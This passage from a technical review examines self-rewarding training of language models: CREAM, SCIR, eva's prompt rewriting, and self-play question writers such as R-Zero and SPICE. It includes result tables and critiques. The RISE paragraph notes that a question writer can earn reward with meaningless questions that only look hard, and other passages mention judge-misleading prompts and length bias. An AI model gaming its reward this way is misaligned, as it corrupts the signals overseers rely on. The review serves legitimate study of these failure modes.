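| Three judges, lowest reward | 80.66 | 80.98 |
| CREAM with a fixed rate | 80.89 | 81.29 |
| CREAM with a separate rate for each prompt | 81.16 | 82.24 |
| CREAM | 81.72 | 83.37 |

After one round, all the methods are within 1.1 points of each other, too close to rank. After two rounds, CREAM leads by 1.1 to 2.7 points. Multiplying the DPO loss by 0.25, which has roughly the effect of a lower learning rate, kept accuracy steady but didn't produce a second gain. Capping confidence therefore seems to have an effect that smaller steps don't.

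The three judges were models trained with different learning rates, so this method needs three training runs per round. Wang and colleagues searched fixed rates from 0.1 to 0.9. A fixed rate can't reproduce CREAM's schedule, which begins with a mild reversal and then comes close to plain DPO.

CREAM's average accuracy after two rounds varies by up to 2 points depending on which reasonable measure of agreement it uses, which is most of its 2.7-point lead over the plain loop. Accuracy was 82.1 percent with Spearman's correlation, another measure of rank agreement, and 81.4 percent when CREAM checked only whether the judges picked the same best and worst answers.

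### Doubtful pairs are not singled out

CREAM averages the consistency rate over the whole dataset, so it smooths pairs that both judges rank identically as much as pairs that they rank in opposite orders. Giving each prompt its own rate, the obvious improvement, lowered accuracy by 1.1 points after two rounds.

Wang and colleagues also tried using ordinary DPO on prompts whose consistency rate was above a threshold and CREAM's loss on the rest. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, accuracy after two rounds rose from 81.3 to 83.4 percent, the same accuracy as smoothing every pair. If consistency had identified the good labels, using ordinary DPO on them should have improved accuracy.

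They suggest that a consistency rate estimated from one prompt varies too much, and a calculation supports this. For two unrelated rankings of five answers, the rate has a standard deviation of 0.20. The measured spread between prompts in the plain loop was 0.21 in one comparison and 0.19 in the other. Most of that variation could be chance, so a method that relied on it would mostly follow noise. CREAM's benefit probably comes from limiting confidence on all pairs, not from recognizing the bad ones.

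### Weaker models

CREAM also prevented declines on weaker models, where the plain loop did the most damage:

| Model and judge | Before the loop | Plain, round 2 | CREAM, round 1 | CREAM, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, implicit reward | 49.35 | 40.08 | 48.83 | 50.51 |
| Llama 2 13B, implicit reward | 55.41 | 49.33 | 56.11 | 57.46 |
| Llama 3 8B without instruction training, implicit reward | 34.52 | 35.55 | 35.52 | 42.67 |
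| Llama 3 8B, prompted judge | 80.24 | 77.17 | 80.18 | 80.59 |

On Llama 2 7B, CREAM ended 10.4 points above the plain loop but only 1.2 above the starting model. An outside judge with answer keys had raised the same model by 10 points. Consistency kept the weak judge from making the model worse, but it didn't supply the knowledge the judge lacked.

The Llama 3 model without instruction training gained 7.2 points in its second round. Wang and colleagues suggest that CREAM works better once a model has some alignment training, because that training would make the model's implicit reward more meaningful.

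### An independent test

*Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested CREAM and the plain self-rewarding loop on Llama and Qwen models for three rounds. In the main task, the models answered safety-related questions and GPT-5 graded the answers.

CREAM slowed the collapse of Llama-3.2-3B but didn't stop it. The share of good answers fell from 88.6 to 45.4 percent in the plain loop and to 56.4 percent with CREAM. Qwen3-4B improved on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, from 62.4 to 69.6 percent with the plain loop and to 69.8 with CREAM, so CREAM made almost no difference to a model that was already improving. When Zhu and colleagues chose or altered prompts to mislead the judge, CREAM finished ahead of the plain loop in all eight combinations of model and attack, but both still lost quality.

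They also ran a control that shows why a stable judge can matter. They flipped 15 percent of the correct labels that Llama-3.1-8B gave its own answers, which reduced the labels' agreement with GPT-5 from 84.8 to 72.1 percent. After an identical first round, one version continued with its own changing judge and another used a frozen copy of the initial judge. Quality then fell by a further 12.8 points with the changing judge and 0.1 points with the frozen one. Most of the later damage came from bad labels making the judge worse, so that it produced more bad labels.

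Without flipped labels, the frozen judge finished only 0.7 points behind the changing one. In this setting, the judge's improvement contributed little to the gains, but its deterioration could do great harm.

Zhu and colleagues developed a method that stabilizes the judge directly. At the start of each round, they find the directions in parameter space that would change the judge's verdicts on 16 fixed answers, then halve the part of every update that lies in those directions. With this method, Llama-3.2-3B still finished below its starting point, but at 84.4 percent instead of 45.4 percent.

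Steadying the judge lowered the scores of the three stronger models by 0.2 to 0.3 points. Qwen2.5-7B gained 2.2, 1.0 and 0.3 points in successive plain rounds, and 0.8, 1.1 and 1.4 with the steadied judge, which left it 0.2 points lower after three rounds. This delayed the gains without increasing their total, so here too steadying the judge helped more against decline than against flattening.

### Agreement on the same mistakes

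How much agreement reveals depends on how different the judges' errors are. Suppose one answer in every pair is truly better, two judges have an average accuracy of $a$, and they agree on a share $A$ of the pairs. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so their accuracy on the pairs where they agree is

$$\frac{a-(1-A)/2}{A}$$

Suppose two judges are each right 70 percent of the time, about the best accuracy in *CREAM*. If their errors are independent, they agree on 58 percent of pairs and are right on 84 percent of those. If they agree on 92 percent of pairs, as in CREAM's second round, they are right on only 72 percent of those. Agreement from a near-copy of the first judge therefore adds almost no evidence that the verdict is correct, and a rising consistency rate shows that the judge has improved only if accuracy rises too.

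Wang and colleagues tested a less similar second judge by replacing the previous model with the outside reward model in the first round. Average accuracy was 1.3 points higher on Llama 2 7B and 0.1 points lower on Llama 3. An independent second judge seems to help most when the model's own judge is weak, though the 1.3-point gain is not much more than one standard error.

Self-rewarding also fails this way in reinforcement learning. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) studies models that write several answers to a problem and reward the ones that match the majority. This rule makes no errors when the majority is right. But suppose the right answer is 48, and out of ten attempts six give 42, three give 48 and one gives 50. The rule then rewards the six wrong answers and gives nothing to the three right ones, so nine of the ten rewards are wrong.

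In one experiment, researchers trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic problems with deliberately corrupted rewards to separate the effects of different reward errors. At the same overall error rate, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. Tying the reward more closely to the model's own majority answer strengthened learning where that answer was right but reinforced errors where it was wrong.

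Their remedy pools answers from several different models before voting. It improved on the best self-rewarding baseline by 6.2 percent and came within 3.6 percent of training with known answers. The experiments used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers rather than DPO on open-ended requests, but the argument about shared errors still applies. Shared errors may also explain why the three judges in *CREAM* helped so little, since they were versions of one model that differed only in learning rate.

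### Agreement between two kinds of judge

SCIR compares two judges that are likely to make more varied mistakes, the prompted judge and the implicit reward. In each round, Zhou and colleagues have the model write four answers to each of 4,000 prompts and pick an unlabeled pair at random. Both judges then estimate the probability that the first answer is better, and they do so again at every training step as the model changes. The prompted judge's estimate is its probability of naming the first answer as the winner, averaged over two wordings of the judging prompt and both orders of the answers to reduce its sensitivity to wording and position.

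If both judges favor the same answer, DPO trains on the pair with that label. If they disagree, the pair gets no DPO update. A second loss term trains the judges to agree. Let $p$ be the implicit reward's probability for the first answer and $q$ the prompted judge's. When the implicit reward favors either answer with a probability above 0.7, SCIR holds $p$ fixed and trains $q$ to minimize the divergence from $p$ plus the entropy of $q$, a measure of its uncertainty. The two parts add up to

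$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+H(q)=-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

For a fixed $p$, this loss is linear in $q$, so its minimum is at $q=0$ or $q=1$. If $p$ is 0.8, the loss is 0.78 at $q=0.6$, 0.36 at $q=0.9$ and 0.22 at $q=1$. The term therefore trains the prompted judge to be certain of whatever the implicit reward prefers, not 80 percent sure of it. A matching term trains the implicit reward toward the prompted judge when that judge is more than 70 percent sure.

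Consistency training raises agreement between the judges regardless of which one is right. Filtering out pairs on which they disagree also doesn't fully prevent those pairs from affecting the model. The consistency loss moves the implicit reward toward the prompted judge's choice, which changes how likely the model is to write each answer, even on pairs that the filter excludes from DPO. Zhou and colleagues note that this loss also optimizes the DPO objective.

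The consistency rate rose over the rounds, both on new pairs and on pairs already trained on. Accuracy on RewardBench is better evidence that the judges improved, because SCIR doesn't train on those pairs. When SCIR's two judges agreed, they were considerably more accurate than the plain loop's judges were when they agreed. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, this accuracy rose from round to round with SCIR but fell in the plain loop.

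### SCIR's results on Mistral

| Model | Measure | Before the loop | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Length-controlled win rate | 10.81 | 14.51 | 18.49 | 24.92 |
| Mistral 7B | Raw win rate | 5.96 | 11.06 | 17.02 | 23.85 |
| Mistral 7B | Average answer length | 953 | 1,332 | 1,753 | 1,941 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Length-controlled win rate | 22.06 | 28.81 | 34.83 | 35.02 |
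| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Raw win rate | 17.64 | 29.81 | 34.16 | 35.90 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Average answer length | 1,576 | 2,122 | 2,004 | 2,161 |

The gains on Mistral 7B grew from 3.7 to 4.0 and then 6.4 points, and the model finished 9 points ahead of the same model trained with the outside judge Skywork. Its answers doubled in length, which may explain part of the rise in the raw win rate, but the length-controlled win rate also rose, by 14 points. The MT-Bench score rose from 5.39 to 6.18, mostly in the first round. Accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K barely changed.

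Mistral-7B-Instruct gained 6.8 points, then 6.0, then only 0.2. The standard error of the last change is about 2.4 points, so a moderate further gain is possible, but the run appears to have saturated, though it finished 11 points ahead of the plain loop. SCIR also subtracts a length penalty from the judges' scores. The penalty began in this model's second round, when average length fell slightly.

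SCIR's prompted judge compares two answers directly, whereas the plain loop's judge scores one answer at a time. The two judges also learned from different grading examples. Some of SCIR's advantage could come from its easier judging format rather than its use of agreement.

Zhou and colleagues tested the components by repeating the third round on Mistral 7B with one removed at a time:

| Version of the third round | Length-controlled win rate |
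|---|---|
| Full SCIR | 24.92 |
| Without the consistency loss | 22.69 |
| Without the agreement filter and relabeling | 22.43 |
| With a single judging prompt | 23.84 |
| Without the length penalty | 23.44 |
| Without the adaptive reference model | 23.58 |

The adaptive reference model chooses, for each pair, whether DPO uses the original Mistral or the model at the start of the round as its reference. Each removal lowered the score by 1.1 to 2.5 points, but the standard error of each difference is about 2.1. Every version started from the second-round model, which scored 18.49, and still gained at least 3.9 points. The table can't show how much of the 14-point total comes from consistency, because no version removes both consistency components or starts from the first round. There seems to be no independent replication of SCIR.

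### Confidence on individual pairs

Later work uses a judge's confidence in a single verdict, which could identify doubtful pairs better than the agreement between two rankings of five answers. *CAMEL* (2026) measures confidence as the gap between the log-probabilities of a judge's two possible verdicts. Accuracy rose sharply with this gap, and most errors occurred where it was small.

Researchers have used such confidence scores to weight pairs or to discard them. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) keeps every pair but multiplies each pair's loss by the confidence of the smaller model that labels it. That model first learns to label from existing preference data, so the method isn't purely self-rewarding.

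The method in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) learns how much weight to give each pair, partly using labels from the implicit reward. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, it would keep a label only if the implicit reward gave one answer a probability of at least 0.8. It also tests whether the judgment stays the same when the text is reworded without changing its meaning. This guards against judgments that depend on wording, but a judge that favors longer answers would probably pass, since rewording needn't change which answer is longer.

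*Confidence as a Reward* (2025) selects pairs of correct and incorrect solutions with the largest difference in the model's confidence. *ConsistRM* (2026) trains the judge on signals of its own consistency, without human feedback. On tests of judging, it reports gains of 1.3 points for Qwen3-14B and 1.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

Filtering by confidence with a fixed threshold should leave fewer training pairs as self-rewarding training continues. As a model's answers become more alike in quality, a well-calibrated judge is confident about fewer comparisons between them.

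## Experiments with harder and better-chosen prompts

Discarding doubtful pairs can't fix a training loop whose prompts no longer separate good answers from bad ones. Harder prompts raise scores, in one experiment about as much as new human-written prompts did, but they have not ended saturation. Gains from rewritten prompts usually shrank after the first round of rewriting, and when models answered their own questions, their answers became less accurate as the questions got harder.

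### How prompts stop producing pairs

Suppose an answer is simply right or wrong, and the model gets a prompt right with probability $p$. Four independent answers are all right with probability $p^4$ and all wrong with probability $(1-p)^4$. The chance of getting at least one of each, which a useful pair requires, is

$$1-p^4-(1-p)^4$$

| Chance of a right answer | Useful pair from 4 answers | Useful pair from 16 answers |
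|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 87.5% | nearly 100% |
| 0.80 | 59% | 97% |
| 0.95 | 19% | 56% |
| 0.99 | 4% | 15% |

The formula gives the same value for $p$ and $1-p$, so a prompt that the model almost never solves is as useless as one that it almost always solves. Sampling more answers helps, but at a 99 percent success rate even 16 answers produce no pair on most prompts. Pang and colleagues saw this on ARC-Challenge, where their number of pairs fell by three quarters in three rounds.

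The loss is harder to see when the judge is unreliable. Suppose the judge misgrades one answer in five, and the model is right 95 percent of the time. Then 65 percent of prompts still yield a pair, but in 82 percent of those pairs both answers are right or both are wrong. When the model is right half the time, that share is only 32 percent.

A self-rewarding loop could instead train the model to imitate its good answers to easy prompts, since imitation needs no rejected answer. Yuan and colleagues tried this with 11,254 answers that their model had given a perfect score. The resulting model won 29 percent of its comparisons with the supervised baseline and lost 30 percent, so the extra answers produced no measurable improvement.

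### Where self-rewarding prompts come from

In the original experiment, a frozen Llama 2-Chat 70B wrote the prompts. To save time, Yuan and colleagues had it write a pool of them in advance. Each request showed the model eight example prompts, six from the human-written seed set and two generated earlier, and asked for more. Filters then removed prompts based on length, certain keywords and how closely their wording matched other prompts.

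Yuan and colleagues did check whether the trained models could take over writing new prompts. They built 30 requests from the seed examples and read what each of their three models wrote. All three produced new instructions every time, although the two later models often went on to answer their own instructions, which would require some clean-up. They checked these instructions for novelty but report no check of the training prompts' difficulty. In a map of the data, the generated prompts cover much the same region as the human ones. Yuan and colleagues wanted that overlap, but it also suggests that the pool did not reach far beyond the seed prompts.

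Yuan and colleagues suspect that the seed prompts contained too little reasoning, which may have limited what the model learned. Over two rounds, its MT-Bench score rose by 0.34 points on mathematics, coding and reasoning, compared with 0.55 on the other categories.

Self-written prompts can't explain the plateaus in *CREAM*, SCIR or *Temporal Self-Rewarding*, because all three drew on existing prompt sets. Those prompts may still have become too easy. No published study seems to compare the plain loop on its own prompts with the same loop on human-written ones, so the effect of self-written prompts on saturation is unknown.

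### Rewriting the most informative prompts

Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, choose prompts by how much the model's answers to them differ in quality. Their method, eva, gives each prompt $x$ the weight

$$\text{info}(x)=\max_i r(x,y_i)-\min_i r(x,y_i)$$

where $y_1,\dots,y_6$ are six answers from the current model and $r$ is the score from an outside reward model. If a prompt is too easy, all six answers score well. If it is too hard, they all score badly. In both cases the gap is small.

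Suppose the six answers about the wine stain score between 0.55 and 0.60, while the answers to a request for a rental contract score between 0.42 and 0.62. The contract prompt has four times the weight, so eva is four times as likely to draw it. Eva draws a quarter of the prompts this way, then has a language model rewrite each one in four successive steps by adding constraints, asking for more reasoning or moving to a related topic. If eva draws the wine-stain prompt, the rewrite might ask about a week-old stain on a shirt that has already been through a hot dryer. The next training set is 80 percent rewritten prompts and 20 percent originals. The rest of the round is the same as in the plain loop, except that the reward model judges the answers.

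Ye and colleagues started from Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model that had already gone through instruction training. They ran one ordinary DPO round on human prompts and then up to three rounds with eva. These are Arena-Hard scores, with a baseline that got new human prompts every round:

| Prompts per round | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, new human prompts | 41.3 | 51.6 | 59.8 | 61.2 | |
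| 10,000, eva from round 2 | 41.3 | 51.6 | 60.1 | 62.0 | 62.2 |
| 20,000, new human prompts | 41.3 | 53.2 | 47.0 | 46.8 | |
| 20,000, eva from round 2 | 41.3 | 53.2 | 59.5 | 60.0 | 61.4 |
| 60,000, eva from round 2 | 41.3 | 58.9 | 59.6 | 61.9 | |

With 10,000 prompts, rewriting did about as well as new human prompts, so it can replace them when they run out. But the gains shrank from 8.5 points in the first rewriting to 1.9 in the second and 0.2 in the third. This may be partly because the later rewritings made the prompts only slightly harder. A Gemini model rated the prompts' complexity on a five-point scale, and the average rose from 2.90 to 3.84 after the first rewriting, then only to 3.92 and 3.98.

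The 20,000-prompt runs fit less well, because the second set of human prompts lowered the score by 6 points in those runs but raised it by 8 points in the smaller run. Ye and colleagues conjecture that a network becomes less able to learn as training continues. They also suggest that harder prompts are more difficult both for the model to answer and for the reward model to judge.

Longer answers may explain part of the Arena-Hard gain, since average answer length grew from 651 to 733 in the first eva round. In the same round, the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate rose only from 55.0 to 55.4 percent, well within the error. GSM8K accuracy was also flat, moving from 24.6 to 24.3 percent.

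### What selection and rewriting each contribute

Ye and colleagues repeated the first eva round with different rules for choosing prompts:

| Prompts for the second round | Arena-Hard | Length-controlled AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (model after round 1) | 51.6 | 55.0 |
| Weighted by the gap, not rewritten | 55.3 | 54.2 |
| Drawn at random, rewritten | 57.5 | 53.4 |
| Weighted by the variance of the scores, rewritten | 54.8 | 54.6 |
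| Weighted towards small gaps, rewritten | 52.3 | 53.8 |
| Weighted by the gap, rewritten (eva) | 60.1 | 55.4 |

Rewriting random prompts accounted for 5.9 points of the 8.5-point gain on Arena-Hard, and choosing prompts by the gap between their answers added the other 2.6. Favoring prompts with small gaps removed almost all of the gain, which supports the idea that a prompt is useful only if its answers differ.

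The 5.3-point difference between selecting prompts by variance and selecting them by gap is puzzling. The variance of six scores must lie between one twelfth and one quarter of the squared gap, so the two rules should favor mostly the same prompts. Ye and colleagues report only a weak correlation between the two measures, which is hard to reconcile with these limits if both use the same six scores. If they do, part of the difference may be chance, and the 2.6 points from selection are uncertain too.

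The style of rewriting also mattered. Asking for more complex prompts gave 60.6 on Arena-Hard, while writing Self-Instruct-style variations, as Yuan and colleagues did for their pool, gave 57.2.

A version of eva that rewrites prompts continuously during reinforcement learning did better on the length-controlled measure. Its win rate was 55.0 percent after training on 10,000 prompts, 57.1 percent after 20,000 and 61.0 percent after 30,000, with all the prompts derived from the same 10,000 human ones. The second gain was larger than the first, perhaps because the method measures each prompt against a nearly current model. Ordinary training on 60,000 human prompts reached 62.9 percent.

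### The reward model behind eva

eva depends on its reward model twice, to choose the prompts and to label the answers. Ye and colleagues treat that model as a fixed, reliable judge, so their results don't show how eva would work in a self-rewarding loop. With a 27-billion-parameter reward model in place of the default 8-billion one, the length-controlled win rate was 56.1 instead of 55.4 percent and the Arena-Hard score was 60.3 instead of 60.1. They interpret this as a sign that eva improves with better judges, but the differences are too small to establish it.

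A weak judge would distort the choice of prompts, because its errors widen the gap between the best and worst scores. Suppose two prompts have four answers each, under the normal model from the mathematics of noisy labels. The first has a quality spread of 0.25 and a judge error of 0.5, and the second has a spread of 0.5 and an error of 0.1. The judge's scores have average gaps of 1.15 and 1.05, so eva would slightly prefer the first prompt. But the average difference in true quality between the answers scored best and worst is 0.23 for the first prompt and 1.01 for the second. A self-rewarding model that chose prompts this way would favor the ones it judges least accurately, unless it first averaged many gradings of each answer.

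### Training a model to write questions

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts without human prompts instead of rewriting existing ones. It makes two copies of one base model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. Both learn by GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several outputs for the same request and favors those with above-average rewards.

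For each question, the Solver writes ten answers, and the most common one becomes the label. If $\hat p$ is the share of answers that match the label, the Challenger's reward is

$$1-2\,\bigl|\hat p-\tfrac12\bigr|$$

minus a penalty for resembling other questions in the batch. The reward is highest when exactly half of the answers agree. The choice of one half comes from a bound under which the Solver's room for improvement is at least proportional to $p(1-p)$. The pair calculation leads to the same target, since with $v=p(1-p)$ the chance of a useful pair from four answers equals $4v-2v^2$, which rises with $v$.

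The trained Challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and Huang and colleagues keep those on which three to seven of the ten answers match the label. The Solver trains on the kept questions, with a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise, and a new round begins.

These are the results for Qwen3-4B, whose average over seven mathematics tests was 42.58 before training. Two outside models, GPT-4o and Gemini, checked the labels on separate samples of questions:

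| Round | Mathematics score | Correct labels, GPT-4o | Correct labels, Gemini | Score with one shared model | Its correct labels, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.06 | 79% | 71.0% | 47.31 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.44 | 69% | 56.2% | 46.95 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.07 | 63% | 48.8% | 45.57 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.52 | | 42.2% | 43.89 | 33.8% |

The first round added 5.5 points, the next two added 1.0 combined, and the fourth lost 2.6. Meanwhile, the questions got harder. According to GPT-4o, the Solver from the first round answered 59 percent of that round's questions correctly and 47 percent of the third round's. A larger related model, Qwen3-8B, gained 4.2, 0.5 and 0.9 points in three rounds on the *R-Zero* project page. The paper's figures for that model differ by up to a point, but they also show most of the gain in the first round.

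Much of that gain didn't require a trained Challenger. Questions from an untrained Challenger gave 3.5 of the 5.1 points in the paper's main results on the 8B model, and 2.4 of the 7.4 points on the 4B model.

The last two columns of the table are closest to self-rewarding training, because a single model writes the questions and answers them. That model's labels were worse from the start, and its score peaked after one round. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

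### Bad labels and the later decline

Huang and colleagues doubt that falling label accuracy is the main cause of the fourth-round drop. They ran the same loop on models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. In any given round, all three model sizes had nearly the same label accuracy, about 70 percent in the first and 44 percent in the fourth. But the 0.6B model peaked after the first round, the 1.7B model after the second and the 4B model after the third, so the decline does not begin at a single accuracy level. They propose that training only on self-made data also reduces the models' diversity.

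Their comparison rules out a common threshold, but smaller models may tolerate fewer wrong labels. Telling the two explanations apart would require repeating a round on the same questions with correct answers.

An experiment with human-labeled problems hints that the model was damaged before its score dropped. Huang and colleagues took the 4B model from each round and trained it further on these problems. The final score was 50.55 for the first-round model, 51.34 for the second and 49.62 for the third. The third-round model had the highest score before this extra training but the lowest after it. Training the base model on human-labeled problems alone raised its score to 48.99, about as high as three rounds of R-Zero did.

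### Informative questions and reliable labels

The target of one half conflicts with majority voting. Suppose the model gives either the right answer, with probability $p$, or one particular wrong answer. The majority of ten votes decides the label, with ties broken at random. A wrong label trains the model toward the wrong answer, so the useful signal is roughly the chance of getting a pair multiplied by the difference between the shares of correct and wrong labels.

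| Chance of a right answer | Useful pair from 4 answers | Correct label from 10 votes | Useful signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34% | 99.9% | 0.34 |
| 0.8 | 59% | 98% | 0.57 |
| 0.7 | 75% | 90% | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 84% | 73% | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 50% | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 75% | 10% | −0.60 |

With an answer key, the most useful questions would be those the model gets right half the time. With voted labels, those questions don't help in this example, and the best ones are those the model gets right about three times in four. Training on questions it gets right less than half the time makes it worse. This is the worst case, though, where all the wrong votes go to a single answer. If they are scattered over many answers, the right one can win with well under half the votes, and the best success rate to target moves back towards one half.

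*Learning What to Practice* (2026) uses a filter that distinguishes a leading answer with one strong rival from one with many weak rivals. If ten answers split five, four and one, the leading answer has half the votes, as it does when the other five votes all go to different answers. If those shares are the model's true probabilities, a new set of ten votes would pick a different label about 37 percent of the time in the first case and 11 percent in the second. The filter therefore requires both a moderate share for the leading answer and a sufficient ratio between its share and the runner-up's. It protects against labels that change from vote to vote, but not against errors the model makes consistently.

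A question can also split the votes because it is badly posed. *RISE* (2026), which trains models on questions about images, warns that a question writer can earn its reward with meaningless or unanswerable questions that only look difficult. To prevent this, it adds a supervisor that checks the question and the voted answer. The supervisor has the same parameters as the Solver, so it may miss the Solver's mistakes.

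Researchers have also tried to keep the questions close to real ones. *D²Evo* (2026) gives the question writer real problems that the current Solver gets right at a moderate rate and has it write similar ones. *R-Few*, the method in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), uses a small set of human-labeled examples to guide the question writer and train the Solver. It scored 3.0 points higher than R-Zero on Qwen3-8B.

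Difficulty estimates also go out of date, since a question that was informative before a round may be easy after it. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) re-estimates the difficulty of stored problems from the Solver's latest attempts and gives hard problems half of the sampling weight. It also draws a fifth of each training set from earlier rounds so that the model doesn't forget older kinds of problems.

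### Answers from outside the model

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) takes answers from documents instead of using voting. A single model plays two roles. As the Challenger, it reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents, writes a question and takes the answer from the text. As the Reasoner, it must answer the question without seeing the passage.

The Reasoner tries each question eight times. The Challenger's reward depends on the variance $v$ of the results, which is $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ when a share $\hat p$ of the attempts match the document's answer:

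$$r=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(v-0.25)^2}{0.02}\right)$$

A question scores 1 if the Reasoner answers it correctly in four of eight attempts, 0.82 if in two or six, 0.37 if in one or seven, and 0.04 if in none or all eight.

One of their examples uses a passage about the size of the solar system. Early in training, the Challenger asked for the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. Later, it described an alien planet with perfect eclipses and asked for the distance to its star, which takes several steps of proportional reasoning. The intended answer, 149.6 million kilometers, still comes from the passage, but the invented scenario doesn't necessarily lead to that number, and the exact calculation gives 149.7 million. The document therefore gives less protection against wrong labels as questions move from recall to reasoning.

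SPICE, by Liu and colleagues, raised Qwen3-4B's average over 11 tests from 35.8 to 44.9, while R-Zero reached 39.5 in the same setup. Training against a fixed 32-billion-parameter question writer gave 43.0, so a stronger writer did not make up for the lack of adaptation. In the experiment that tested the documents' effect, SPICE reached 43.9 with outside documents and 40.7 without them, so the documents accounted for about 3 of the 8 points gained.

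SPICE also compares rewards for the Challenger, with everything else unchanged. Rewarding it only for the Reasoner's failures, so that the hardest questions earn the most, gave 40.7. R-Zero's reward gave 43.6 and the variance reward 44.9. Harder questions are therefore not always better, even when their answers come from documents.

Between training steps 200 and 640, the questions kept getting harder and the Reasoner kept improving. The score of a Reasoner frozen at step 200 fell from 55 to 35 percent on later questions. On questions from the Challenger frozen at that step, later Reasoners improved from 55 to 85 percent. So neither role had stalled by step 640, but benchmark gains can shrink while questions still get harder. *π-Play* (2026) also reports that questions got harder during training, as a fixed model's score dropped from 57.1 to 45.1 on later question sets.

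Other systems differ mainly in where the answers come from. *Absolute Zero* (2025) has one model write and solve programming tasks, since running the code checks the result. It reached 40.7 in the comparison by Liu and colleagues, ahead of R-Zero but behind SPICE. *WIST* (2026) takes its questions from web documents that the solver can't see, and again gives the highest reward when the solver succeeds half the time. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a question writer and a solver with an outside search system. *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026) builds questions by following links in a database of facts. The links limit how complicated a question can become, and the share of valid questions rose during training.

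### Open-ended requests

Most of these methods need answers that a program can compare, and requests for advice or stories don't have such answers. Huang and colleagues name this as a limitation of R-Zero. *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended writing. *J-Zero* (2026) combines the question writer and solver with a judge, which brings the approach closer to self-rewarding training.

For open-ended requests, harder prompts can produce answers that differ more in quality, but the judge may also make larger errors on them. The formula for the true gap between chosen and rejected answers gives a rough break-even point. With a quality spread of 0.25 and a judge error of 0.5, four similar answers gave a true gap of 0.23. If harder prompts double the spread and leave the error unchanged, the gap roughly triples to 0.73. If the error also triples, the gap is still 0.33. The gap falls below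 0.23 only when the judge's error grows more than about fourfold. By this estimate, a self-rewarding loop could benefit from considerably harder prompts, provided the judge's errors stay random and don't start to favor worse answers.
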